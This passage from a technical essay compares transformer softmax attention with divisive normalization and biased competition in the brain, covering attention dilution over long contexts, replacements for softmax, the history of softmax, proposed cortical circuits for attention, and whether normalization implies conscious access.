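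Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head's weights were sharply concentrated on the right item at those sizes, but they spread out as the researchers kept doubling the size of the set.

In a much larger test, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question (*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*). Training used 256 documents at a time. On MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, the model chose correctly 95.8 percent of the time among 500 documents but only 0.2 percent among 10,000, or about a million tokens.

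To find out why, Gollapudi and colleagues split one attention layer's output into the part from the relevant document and the part from all the others. The relevant document's share fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of the whole output fell by only about 36 percent, so the irrelevant documents had replaced the relevant one. The network couldn't discard them through their values, as it can with the "ignore" tokens, probably because any document might be the answer to some question.

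There was a ranking problem as well as dilution. At least one head in that layer gave the relevant document the highest score for 98 percent of questions with 500 documents, but for only 8 percent with 10,000. Softmax and most possible replacements preserve the order of the scores, so replacing softmax with one of them in that layer can't correct a wrong ranking.

Gollapudi and colleagues then tried three remedies, training a modified model for each of the first two. One adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, as $\sigma$ does in the neural equation. Another multiplies the logits by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a learned scale. The third keeps only the 256 documents with the highest scores in a middle layer and excludes the rest from later attention. The table gives the percentage of correct choices among 10,000 documents. (HotpotQA is a set of questions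 that require information from more than one document. A dense retriever is a conventional search system that compares one vector for the question with one for each document.)

| Model | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Added constant | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Logits multiplied by $s \log N$ | about 17 | 56.8 |
| Only 256 documents compete | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 |

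The added constant, which makes softmax more like the neural equation, hardly helps. It doesn't grow with the number of documents, so it can't offset a denominator that does. Multiplying by $s \log N$ widens the gap between relevant and irrelevant logits as the collection grows. If the gap was originally $\Delta$, the relevant document's weight becomes roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + N^{1 - s\Delta}}$$

which doesn't shrink with $N$ as long as $s\Delta$ is at least 1. In the trained model the improvement was partial, and the relevant document still received only 0.019 of the layer's attention at 10,000 documents, up from 0.0018.

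Of the three remedies, limiting the pool works best on both benchmarks. It also makes the network more like the brain, where wiring limits how many competitors a neuron can have. But on LIMIT, a test on which conventional retrievers do poorly, a model that combined a limited pool with the scaled logits was correct only 28 percent of the time with 1,000 documents and 13.5 percent with 10,000. The dense retriever was correct 2.9 percent of the time with 10,000.

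### Replacing softmax

Other researchers have replaced softmax altogether. In an early attempt, Richter and Wattenhofer subtracted the mean of the logits, divided by their standard deviation, and applied a learned gain and offset. This cancels an added constant and a change of scale, so doubling the logits has no effect. It also allows negative weights, so a head can produce outputs that no weighted average of its value vectors could equal.

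They trained more than 25,000 small networks on synthetic tasks. In one task, the network had to point to the smallest, the first or the largest number in a list, depending on what the list contained. In another, it had to find the most common number. Their version was the only one of six designs that did well in every task and setup. A version that used the logits without normalizing them did worse when the network had to gather the answer at a single position. These results suggest that normalization is useful but needn't be softmax, though the tasks were far simpler than language.

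Language models are a more demanding comparison. Gao and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 10.2 billion tokens, using passages of 1,024 tokens, and tested them on passages up to 16 times as long. Their replacement for softmax uses the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^x)$, instead of the exponential in its first stage, and includes the thresholding step described earlier.

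They also tested a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Without division by the sum, the positions in this version don't compete. The table gives the loss on new text, where lower values mean better predictions:

| Attention weights | Loss at 1K tokens | Loss at 8K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.19 | 6.28 |
| Softmax with logits scaled by log length | 3.17 | 6.44 |
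| Sigmoid, no division | 3.19 | 9.59 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the sum | 3.18 | 6.18 |
| Softplus with threshold, power 3 | 3.18 | 6.30 |
| Softplus with threshold, power 15 | 3.19 | 3.32 |

At the training length, the model without division did as well as the one with softmax, so a small language model doesn't need competition between positions to predict text of that length. At 8,000 tokens, adding division reduced the sigmoid version's loss from 9.59 to 6.18. Division therefore seems to matter more for handling lengths not seen in training than for the basic operation of a transformer.

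The large improvement at 8,000 tokens also depends on an extreme exponent. With an exponent of 3, which is within the range reported for neurons, the softplus version did no better than softmax. It needed an exponent of 15 to keep the loss nearly flat.

A flat loss doesn't prove that a model uses distant text, because nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. So Gao and colleagues also hid a passkey at a random place in a long passage and asked the models to retrieve it. The softmax model succeeded 64 percent of the time at 1,000 tokens and never at 1,500 or more. The softplus model with a power of 15 did better but still got worse with length, succeeding 86 percent of the time at 1,000 tokens, 45 percent at 1,500 and 20 percent at 4,000. Their method is slower than ordinary attention and needs more memory, and the largest model they tried had 355 million parameters.

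Scaling the logits by the logarithm of length helped Gollapudi and colleagues' model but not Gao and colleagues' models, possibly because longer passages gave the latter both more competitors and position numbers they had never seen in training. Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each document, so their model mainly had to cope with more competitors, which makes their experiment the better test of dilution itself.

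Another family of normalizers, called α-entmax, can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a case in which $k$ relevant tokens share one logit and all the others share a lower one. With $\alpha$ above 1, the relevant tokens keep weights of about $1/k$ at any length if the gap between the two logits is at least

$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha - 1)}}{\alpha - 1}$$

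With α-entmax at $\alpha = 2$, a score gap of 1 gives a single relevant token all the weight, even among a million tokens. Softmax would need a gap of 13.8 to give that token half the weight. Dilution is therefore a property of softmax and not of competition in general. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a recent system, DashAttention, that uses α-entmax to choose which blocks of text compete.

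### The source of the bias

Desimone and Duncan's attentional template is separate from the visual input, whereas a transformer's self-attention computes its queries from the same vectors as its keys. In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) concluded that goals and expectations cannot influence a vision transformer, because information flows only from its lower layers to its higher ones. They argued that it could at best implement bottom-up attention, which depends only on the stimulus.

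This is true of a network that receives only an image. Given the same picture, it computes the same weights whether the user wants to find a face or a set of keys. But a language model's input can include the task. In Gollapudi and colleagues' model, the question works as a template even though it arrives as input, because it influences the queries and so determines which documents receive weight.

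But a bias of this kind can't always change how the items are represented. Gollapudi and colleagues' model encodes each document separately, before it reads the question, so that it can reuse the encodings for many questions. The question can then change how much each document contributes, but not how the network represents it. In monkeys, by contrast, attention changes the responses of neurons in V4 and even V1. Other transformers can come closer to this effect if the question precedes the documents, since every document token can then attend to it.

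### One step or many

Biased competition takes time. In the V4 recordings described earlier, the target began to outweigh the distractor only after about 150 milliseconds. Softmax computes its weights in one step, so it has no early phase in which a distractor affects the output as strongly as the target.

In a simple competition, one step can give the same result as many. Suppose two items have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and each round squares the shares and divides them by their sum. The stronger item's share rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. Raising the original shares to the eighth power and dividing once also gives 0.96. Gao and colleagues similarly liken their large exponent to many rounds of mutual inhibition.

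The shortcut works only if nothing changes between rounds. Feedback could alter the bias partway through, or a new stimulus could appear before the first competition ends. A transformer's layers can provide some flexibility, because each layer computes new queries and keys from the previous layer's output. But each layer has its own learned matrices, and the number of layers is fixed, so a difficult competition can't keep running until it settles.

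### Grouping or attention?

Mehrani and Tsotsos also argued that self-attention serves a different function from human attention. On their account, the dot product measures how similar two tokens are, and attention then moves each token's vector toward those of similar tokens. This would make tokens with shared features more alike, similar to how people see scattered red dots as one group. They compared the process to relaxation labelling, a computer vision method that updates the interpretation of each part of an image to fit its neighbours. The updates usually repeat until the interpretations agree, whereas each transformer layer performs one round of updates.

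They tested five families of vision transformers on 1,800 images, each with two groups of shapes in alternating rows. The groups differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the average outputs of an attention layer for the two groups, after rescaling to between 0 and 1, the grouping index is

$$\frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

The average index was clearly above zero in nearly every layer of every model. This is rather weak evidence of grouping, because the index is an absolute difference, so even random differences between the groups would give an average above zero.

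A second experiment tested whether attention layers pick out an item that differs from its surroundings, such as one red shape among green ones. People usually notice such an item almost at once. Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged each layer's output over all its channels to make a map of salience, then searched the map from its highest point downward. On 2,514 artificial images, the search found the odd item no more often than chance for most models. On 2,001 photographs, nearly all the models gave more salience to the distractors than to the odd item. Convolutional networks designed to predict salience did better, although they had no attention layers.

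These results show that an attention layer's output is a poor map of salience, but they are weaker evidence that the layer fails to select. A patch's output reflects what it gathers from the image, whereas its priority would appear in the weight it receives from other patches. Averaging the channels also assumes that important patches have high average outputs. And the networks had not learned to find odd items, so Mehrani and Tsotsos suggest training them further on photographs that contain them.

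Later work challenges the claim that self-attention only groups similar things. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so a query and a key can have a high dot product even if their tokens aren't alike. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) analysed the product of the two matrices. In many models, early layers favoured similar tokens, as grouping would require, but later layers attended increasingly to dissimilar ones. Some interactions in the later layers linked different objects, or an object and its background.

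*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) reports a similar change in vision transformers that judge relations between objects. Tokens in early layers attend mostly to other parts of the same object, and around the sixth layer they begin to attend to other objects. So grouping describes the early layers fairly well but not the later ones. But neither study removes the objection about goals, because comparing two objects differs from selecting one for a task.

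Grouping and attention may also be less separate than Mehrani and Tsotsos's title suggests. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) builds on the idea that people group the parts of an object as attention spreads through it, and models this as attention spreading between patches with similar transformer features. If people do group objects this way, grouping is one function of attention.

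### A transformer with a memory

One way to test the objection about goals is to give a vision transformer a memory that feeds back into its attention. Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025) did this in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, using a small network and a task from monkey experiments. A cue appeared at one of two locations and then vanished. After a blank screen, four striped patches appeared, and on half the trials one of them later changed orientation. The network received a reward for reporting a change or, if nothing changed, for waiting until the end. The cue also showed the probability, from 25 to 100 percent, that any change would occur at its location.

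The network learned to use the cue. When the cue was fully reliable, the network detected a change of 10 degrees about 50 percent of the time at the cued location and about 15 percent at an uncued one. When the cue was 25 percent reliable, which carries no information with four patches, the difference mostly disappeared. Attention stayed on the cued location through the blank screen, spread almost evenly across the patches when they appeared, and returned to the cued location just before a change was due.

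Morgan and colleagues also altered the attention weights directly. Shifting them toward a location when the change occurred affected how often the network reported changes, but shifting them when the cue appeared had little effect. In experiments on monkeys, the effect of stimulating the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in attention, depended on timing in the same way.

Feedback alone did not produce these effects. Two versions of the network that learned from correct answers instead of rewards performed the task reasonably well, but the cue made little difference to how well they detected changes. The way memory entered the attention layer also mattered. Cues only weakly influenced a version that treated the contents of memory as extra tokens, much as a prompt supplies a task to a language model.

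Another version added memory to the queries and keys. If $q$ and $k$ come from the image and $q'$ and $k'$ from memory, each logit is

$$(q + q') \cdot (k + k') = q \cdot k + (q \cdot k' + q' \cdot k + q' \cdot k')$$

The terms in brackets act as a bias on the logit from the image, so this version is the closest to the Reynolds–Heeger model, but it showed only moderate cueing effects. The successful version multiplied the entries of the image's queries and keys by those from memory before taking the dot product. Memory could then change which features counted toward a match and how sharp the competition was, as well as which location had the advantage. This version also multiplied the values, so the comparison can't separate the effects of better attention weights and changed content. The comparison comes from one small network, and Morgan and colleagues describe the differences mostly qualitatively.

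Morgan and colleagues connect their results to biased competition, but they gave each stimulus its own token. Their experiment therefore included no direct equivalent of two stimuli in one receptive field, the case where biased competition makes its most distinctive prediction. A closer test would be to show a network two objects, separately and together, and measure each object's weight in the combined response with and without a task that favours one of them. Reynolds and colleagues' method for V4 neurons could be used to measure these weights.

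## Was the computation inherited or arrived at separately?

In 1973, more than forty years before the transformer, Grossberg published the equation behind the 1999 model of V4 neurons. Calling it a precursor of softmax attention could mean that machine-learning researchers took the computation from neuroscience, directly or through intermediaries, or that both fields took it from an older source. It could also mean only that neuroscientists used the computation first and machine-learning researchers later reached a similar equation on their own. We can't determine which happened from the equations. Citations and shared authors are better evidence, although a missing citation doesn't prove that nobody knew the earlier work.

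### Grossberg's competing cells

Lee and Maunsell point out that biased competition was first presented as a description without a specific mechanism. Reynolds and colleagues took their mechanism from Grossberg, who had been working on a more general problem that he calls the noise-saturation dilemma (*Recurrent neural networks*, 2013). A scene looks much the same in dim and bright light, even though a cell can respond only within a limited range. Weak inputs may disappear in noise, and strong ones may push every cell to its maximum. In either case, the pattern across the cells is lost.

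In Grossberg's solution, each cell has $B$ excitable sites, of which $x_i$ are active. The cell's own input $I_i$ activates the remaining sites, the inputs to all other cells switch active sites off, and activity decays at rate $A$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -Ax_i + (B - x_i)I_i - x_i\sum_{k \neq i} I_k$$

Networks of this kind are called shunting networks, because the inputs multiply a cell's activity instead of simply adding to it. When the activity settles,

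$$x_i = \frac{B I_i}{A + \sum_k I_k}$$

With $B$ = 100 and $A$ = 10, inputs of 30 and 10 produce activities of 60 and 20. Inputs ten times as strong produce about 73 and 24. The ratio stays at 3 to 1, and the total never exceeds 100.

Grossberg also writes the equation in terms of the logarithm of the input, $K_i = \ln I_i$. If we write out the other cells' inputs in the same way, it becomes

$$x_i = \frac{B e^{K_i}}{A + \sum_k e^{K_k}}$$

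Setting $A$ to 0 and $B$ to 1 turns this into softmax. But Grossberg used the logarithmic form to show that stronger input from a cell's surroundings shifts its response curve toward higher inputs without flattening it, as in recordings from the retina of the mudpuppy, a kind of salamander. The activities in this network are responses, and the network doesn't use them as weights for an average.

Grossberg's 1973 theorems cover networks in which cells excite themselves and inhibit one another. The outcome depends on how steeply the feedback grows with activity. Feedback proportional to activity preserves the pattern but also amplifies noise. If the feedback grows more slowly than activity, all differences between the cells vanish. If it grows faster, for example as the square of activity, the most active cell silences all the others. Softmax approaches this winner-take-all result as its temperature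 falls toward zero. An S-shaped feedback function lets several cells stay active if they start above a threshold.

Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman applied winner-take-all selection to visual attention in 1985. In their model, a map records how conspicuous each location is, and a network picks the highest point. Only the features at that location then pass to a more central representation. Suppressing the winner lets attention move to the next location. The model resembles an attention head with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, because it routes the content at the winning location as well as selecting it.

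Grossberg, Srinivasan and Yazdanbakhsh (2015), in *Binocular fusion and invariant category learning due to predictive remapping during scanning*, trace the main parts of this scheme to Grossberg's earlier work. They also write that Reynolds and Heeger's model uses the same equation for attention as an earlier texture model from Grossberg's group. These are claims of priority by one of the people involved, and coming first doesn't establish that later researchers borrowed the idea. Grossberg and colleagues describe the attention models as "a convergence across models". The 1999 model is a clearer case of influence.

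### Bundesen's weights

A theory from psychology comes closer to the query and key of a transformer. In the theory of visual attention, which Claus Bundesen published in 1990, objects race to enter a visual short-term memory that holds about three or four of them. The judgement that object $x$ has feature $i$ races at the rate

$$v(x,i) = \eta(x,i)\,\beta_i\,\frac{w_x}{\sum_z w_z}, \qquad w_x = \sum_j \eta(x,j)\,\pi_j$$

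Here $\eta(x,i)$ is the strength of the sensory evidence that $x$ has feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ is a bias toward judging that objects have that feature. The weight $w_x$ sets how strongly $x$ competes. It depends on each feature's pertinence $\pi_j$, or how much that feature matters for selection.

An object's weight is the dot product of the list of pertinences, which acts as a query, and the evidence about the object, which acts as its key. Dividing that weight by the sum of all the weights gives the object's share. Suppose a viewer is looking for something red, with pertinences of 0.9 for "red" and 0.1 for "round". A red square with evidence of 0.8 for "red" and 0.1 for "round" gets a weight of 0.73, and a green ball with evidence of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.18, so their shares are 0.80 and 0.20. If the viewer looks for something round instead and the pertinences swap, the same objects get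 shares of 0.17 and 0.83.

Bundesen's equation has no exponential, whereas softmax would turn the same two weights into shares of 0.63 and 0.37. The equation also doesn't average the objects. Judgements about them race independently, and an object's share of the weight affects only the speed of its judgements.

Bundesen's group later found a problem with adding up the contributions of all the features. Ten people reported letters and ignored digits at eight locations. At each location, the weight of a digit was about the same fraction of the weight of a letter. If the contributions were added, the difference between the two weights would be constant instead. The group therefore multiplied a component for location by a component for other features. Softmax also turns separate contributions to a logit into factors, so the revision makes the theory more like softmax in one respect, although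 the contributions of features other than location are still added.

Bundesen, Vangkilde and Petersen (2015) describe Bundesen's 1990 theory as resting on the principle of biased competition. The theory can't have come from Desimone and Duncan's paper, which was published five years later. *A Neural Theory of Visual Attention* (2005) gave Bundesen's equations a neural interpretation, in which receptive fields shift so that more cells process the important objects. An object's share of processing corresponds to the proportion of available cells that process it, whereas in the Reynolds–Heeger model competition changes how strongly each cell fires.

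### Softmax before attention

Softmax has older roots outside neuroscience. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann related the probability of a physical state to an exponential of its energy divided by temperature. The temperature in softmax is named after this term. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. Luce's rule is the same as softmax if each strength is the exponential of a score.

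Bundesen built partly on Luce's work, so Luce's choice rule is an ancestor of his theory. The rule would be a common ancestor of both lines only if softmax attention also descended from it.

The name "softmax" comes from speech recognition. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle (1990) wanted a network's outputs to be the probabilities that a sound belonged to each of several classes. Exponentiating the outputs and dividing each result by the sum of the results makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Bridle called this softmax because it is a smooth version of winner-take-all, which picks the largest value. For values that were already positive, Bridle suggested dividing by their sum, which is divisive normalization without a constant in the denominator.

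Grossberg used division to preserve a pattern in cells with a limited range, while Bridle used it to produce valid probabilities. Bridle remarked of networks designed for statistical recognition that "this is engineering, not biology". Bridle's references include the Boltzmann machine, a neural network based on Boltzmann's distribution, but neither Luce nor any research on biological attention.

In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton used softmax to combine several networks, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. A gating network scores each expert for the current input, and softmax turns the scores into weights $g_j$. If $o_j$ is the output of expert $j$, the combined output is

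$$y = \sum_j g_j\, o_j$$

This has the same form as the output of an attention head. But the experts are a fixed set of networks, and the gate doesn't compare a query with a key for each item.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio brought this kind of weighting to translation in 2014. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, which worked poorly for long sentences. Their network could instead return to the source sentence before producing each word. A small network scored every source position against the translator's current state, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the source vectors helped choose the next word. Vaswani and colleagues cite this work. They used dot products for the scores and let positions within a text attend to one another.

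Neither translation paper cites Grossberg, Koch and Ullman, Bundesen, Desimone and Duncan, or Reynolds and Heeger. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau recalled that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, which involve looking back and forth between two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. Everyday experience of looking may therefore have influenced the design, but there is no sign that models of neural competition did.

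### Where the two lines cross

The two fields were in contact. In 1995, Nowlan, one of the inventors of the mixture of experts, and Terrence Sejnowski, one of the inventors of the Boltzmann machine, published a model of motion processing in area MT. One set of units estimated motion at each location, and another scored how reliable each estimate was. A softmax across locations turned the scores into weights, and the model summed the weighted estimates. This is close to what an attention head computes, and it was published more than twenty years before the transformer. But the model brought a machine-learning method into neuroscience, and a neural origin for softmax attention would require influence in the other direction.

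Other links appeared after softmax attention was in use. A 2015 system for captioning images by Kelvin Xu and colleagues built on Bahdanau's method and cited neuroscience on visual attention. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that researchers had upgraded Hopfield networks, which are models of memory, with a rule that acts like transformer attention. A modified transformer is also mathematically equivalent to models of grid cells, which help the brain represent space. Researchers found these equivalences too late for them to explain where the transformer came from.

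On this evidence, biased competition and divisive normalization are precursors of softmax attention only in the weak sense that they came first and are similar. Neuroscience and machine learning shared some ideas, such as winner-take-all, so we can't rule out indirect influence. But the documented path to the transformer runs through statistics, speech recognition and translation.

### A circuit for attention in the cortex

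The brain could still compute something like softmax attention, whatever the history. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) proposes how circuits linking the cortex and the thalamus might do it. The proposal relies on pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. These cells receive some inputs on basal dendrites, near the cell body, and others on apical dendrites, which extend toward the surface of the brain.

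The basic unit is a microcolumn, a narrow vertical group of about 100 neurons, which compares one query with one key. The computation has four steps.

1. Cells in the upper layers multiply the entries of the query, which arrive at their basal dendrites, by the entries of the key, which arrive at their apical dendrites.
2. Inhibitory neurons divide these products by the total activity of the upper-layer cells in all the microcolumns that share the query.
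3. Deeper cells add up the results and multiply the sum by the value.
4. Another group of deep cells adds up the weighted values from all these microcolumns.

The second step is divisive normalization, and it replaces softmax. Granier and Senn judged softmax hard to implement with neurons, partly because it would need the pooled activity of the deep cells' apical dendrites. They used a simpler method called linear attention, in which the weight of token $j$ for query $i$ is

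$$a_{ij} = \frac{\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{\sum_m \phi(k_m)\cdot\phi(q_i)}$$

The function $\phi$ keeps the entries from being negative. If it sets negative entries to zero, the query at "slept" in the earlier example gives "the", "cat" and "slept" weights of 0.14, 0.57 and 0.29, compared with 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 under softmax. Doubling the query would raise the softmax weight on "cat" to 0.87 but leave its linear weight at 0.57, so with this $\phi$ the circuit can't sharpen the competition by strengthening the query.

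Bundesen's equation has the same form, with evidence as the key and pertinence as the query. Granier and Senn's circuit therefore computes something closer to Bundesen's 1990 theory of human attention than to the softmax of an ordinary transformer.

Each part of the circuit combines an anatomical or physiological finding with a guess about what that part computes:

| Part of the circuit | Evidence that Granier and Senn cite | Conjecture |
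|---|---|---|
| Upper-layer cells control deep cells | Upper-layer cells change the gain of deep cells | The gain represents the match between a query and a key |
| Division | Divisive normalization occurs in the upper layers | The pool consists of the tokens competing for one query |
| Adding up values | One type of deep cell connects to another, with no connection back | The connection computes a weighted sum of values |
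| Combining heads | Single thalamic cells receive input from several cortical areas | Each cortical area acts as one attention head |

The circuit needs a microcolumn for every pair of tokens, so $n$ tokens require $n^2$ microcolumns. Granier and Senn compare this with the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, which has 33 larger columns, each with room for about 33 microcolumns. The match is suggestive, but it comes from one well-studied area. With this design, 1,000 tokens would need a million microcolumns, or about 100 million neurons, roughly ten times as many as the whole mouse cortex has. Linear attention can avoid this growth by combining the keys and values once and reusing the result for every query, but it would require a different circuit.

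Another gap concerns learning. Granier and Senn derived how the connections should change to reduce errors, then looked for rules that each connection could follow using local signals. To get such rules, they removed the division, so the step that most resembles known neural normalization still has no local learning rule.

Granier and Senn write that they "do not claim that the brain implements transformers". *Implementation of a Cortico-Thalamic Transformer for understanding Language Processing* describes an effort to build and train a model with their architecture, so that researchers can compare it with brain data.

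### Transformers mapped onto cortical layers

In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) offer a broader mapping, which they call speculative. In their mapping, each cortical column acts as a token. Values travel from the middle layer of the cortex to the upper layers, keys spread sideways between columns, and queries arrive as feedback from higher areas. A pyramidal cell would detect a match between a query and a key when inputs to its apical and basal dendrites coincide. Experiments have shown that such coincidences can trigger a burst of spikes, but it is conjecture that the burst represents a match.

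König and Negrello acknowledge that it is unclear how the brain could compute softmax across a whole sequence at once. They suggest that local inhibition and divisive normalization approximate it. A cell that detects a strong match fires a burst, which activates inhibitory neurons that suppress less active cells in the same and neighbouring columns. This is plausible as local competition, but a transformer's softmax covers every position the mask allows, however distant. König and Negrello don't explain how local inhibition would produce weights that sum to 1 across all those positions.

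The proposal also maps layer normalization to inhibitory gain control. Layer normalization acts within one token's vector, whereas softmax attention normalizes across tokens. One kind of inhibition might do both, but it would need two different pools, which the proposal doesn't specify.

For early sensory areas, König and Negrello propose a version of attention without flexible matching between queries and keys. Fixed connections between columns determine which inputs influence one another, and synchronized activity helps route them. On this account, the early visual areas where neuroscientists first modelled normalization would lack the part of attention that changes with each query.

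The mapping predicts, for example, that cells in the same column will respond similarly to simple stimuli but differently in complex scenes, because they would belong to different attention heads. It also predicts that changing the context will affect the layers that carry queries and keys more than it affects the input to the middle layer. König and Negrello write that finding none of the predicted patterns would seriously challenge the mapping. Finding them would support it less strongly, since other theories of feedback and context could predict similar effects.

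Other proposals attribute the computation to different parts of the brain. König and Negrello describe models in which astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, provide the normalization. The Transmitter's *Thinking about thinking* suggests that waves travelling across the cortex keep earlier input available, much as a transformer keeps earlier words in its context. Garavaglia and Giunti (2026) propose in *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* that groups of columns could have the functional organization of an attention head without using the standard mathematics. Evidence for their hypothesis therefore wouldn't show that the cortex computes softmax.

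The two most detailed mappings also differ in where queries and keys arrive. In Granier and Senn's mapping, keys arrive at the apical dendrites, whereas in König and Negrello's, queries arrive there. The dot product is the same either way, but the division is not, because attention normalizes over many keys for a single query. Recordings from the two sets of dendrites could help decide between the mappings, because cells within one normalization pool should share the query input, while the keys should differ between microcolumns or columns.

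## Does sharing a canonical computation say anything about access?

The proposals above concern softmax attention in the cortex, but divisive normalization can occur without a cortex. In 2012, Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued that it is a canonical computation, a standard operation that nervous systems apply to many problems. If they are right, finding normalization in a transformer may tell us little about conscious access, in which information becomes available for report, reasoning and deliberate action.

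"Canonical" describes the operation rather than the wiring. In *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, Louie and Glimcher (2019) place canonical computations at the middle of David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. They also note that the term has no standard definition. Besides normalization, Carandini and Heeger's examples were summing weighted inputs and applying a threshold, both common in artificial networks too.

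### From photoreceptors to the value of juice

One equation covers much of Carandini and Heeger's evidence:

$$R = \frac{\gamma I^n}{\sigma^n + I^n + I_m^n}$$

Here $I$ is the input that drives the cell, $I_m$ is other input that only suppresses it, $\gamma$ is the maximum response and $n$ is an exponent. In each system, different things play the two roles:

| System | What drives the cell | What adds to the denominator |
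|---|---|---|
| Photoreceptor in a turtle's retina | Light on the cell | Background light |
| Smell neuron in a fruit fly | An odour that excites the cell's own receptors | Other odours |
| V1 neuron | Stripes at the preferred orientation | Stripes at right angles to them |
| Neuron that combines vision and balance (monkey area MST) | Mostly cues from one sense | Cues from both senses |
| Neuron that signals the value of an eye movement (monkey area LIP) | Juice on offer for looking at one target | Juice on offer for other targets |

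Light levels differ by a factor of about ten billion between an overcast night and a sunny day. As the background brightens, a photoreceptor needs more light to give the same response, so its output depends on contrast more than on absolute brightness. Much of this adjustment happens inside single photoreceptors, without a network.

In the fly, an odour that doesn't excite a neuron still weakens the neuron's response to another odour, and the normalization equation fits this result accurately. Similarly, an MST neuron may respond to a cue from its less effective sense alone, but the same cue can suppress the neuron when the preferred sense is also active. In LIP, the equation fitted responses to combinations of rewards better than models based on absolute value or other measures of relative value.

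Normalization in these cases shares the form of an equation, but the mechanisms differ. A drug that blocks inhibition greatly reduces normalization in the fly, whereas blocking one of the main types of inhibitory receptor in V1 leaves two classic signs of normalization unchanged. Even within V1, the spatial scale, tuning and timing of normalization differ between cortical layers, according to *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation*.

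That form also occurs outside nervous systems. Louie and Glimcher compare the saturating curve of a visual neuron to the Michaelis–Menten equation, which gives the speed of an enzyme-catalysed reaction. A molecule that competes for the enzyme adds a term to the equation's denominator and slows the reaction, just as a second odour weakens the fly neuron's response.

### Normalization under anaesthesia

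In *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009) recorded the responses of a population of V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats to two overlaid striped patterns. The population's response was a weighted sum of its responses to each pattern, and the weights depended strongly on the patterns' relative contrast. When one pattern was much fainter, the response mostly reflected the other, even though the faint pattern could evoke a strong response alone. *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability* used the same kind of stimulus, also in anaesthetised cats.

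Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean later found normalization in awake mice, with a range of strengths similar to those reported in cats and macaques. So V1 normalizes in both awake and anaesthetised animals, but anaesthesia changes how it responds. In *Stimulus relevance modulates contrast adaptation in visual cortex*, a striped pattern suppressed some mouse neurons below their resting activity when the animal was awake but excited them when it was anaesthetised. A related kind of gain control, in which serotonin divides V1 activity, also works in both states, though at high contrast it is weaker in awake mice than in anaesthetised ones (*Separable gain control of ongoing and evoked activity in the visual cortex*).

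Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014), in *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, studied a competition more closely tied to awareness. One eye views a picture, then a different picture flashes in front of the other eye. An awake viewer sees the new picture and loses sight of the old one. In macaque V1, this procedure produced a small but significant change in activity whether the monkeys were awake or anaesthetised. Some of the competition that normally accompanies a change in what an animal sees can therefore continue under anaesthesia.

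### The argument from ubiquity

These findings support a simple argument:

1. Divisive normalization occurs in single photoreceptors and in the cortex of anaesthetised animals.
2. Conscious access does not occur in a photoreceptor or under deep anaesthesia.
3. If normalization were sufficient for access, access would occur wherever normalization does.
4. Normalization is therefore not sufficient for access, and finding it in a transformer cannot by itself show that the transformer has access.

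One clear case is enough for the argument's second step. The fruit fly isn't ideal, because some researchers think insects may be conscious. Anaesthesia is better but not perfect, since an animal that cannot respond might still have some experience. The photoreceptor is the safest case, because a single cell has no separate processes for reasoning or report that its signal could become available to.

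Something can be evidence without being sufficient, so the argument leaves open whether normalization makes access a little more likely. By Bayes' rule, finding normalization multiplies the odds of access by

$$\frac{P(\text{normalization} \mid \text{access})}{P(\text{normalization} \mid \text{no access})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that every system with access uses normalization and that 80 percent of systems without access use it too. Finding normalization in a system then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the probability that the system has access from 10 percent to about 12 percent. The more common normalization is among systems without access, the less finding it raises that probability.

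Normalization could still be necessary for access without being sufficient. In the same way, no brain has access without firing neurons, even though neurons also fire in the retina and under anaesthesia. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes neural representations as "vying for visual awareness" and normalization as a way to regulate their relative strength. If access requires such regulation, a system without any normalization can't have access. Softmax attention would meet this requirement, but so would a photoreceptor, so meeting it doesn't show that a system has access.

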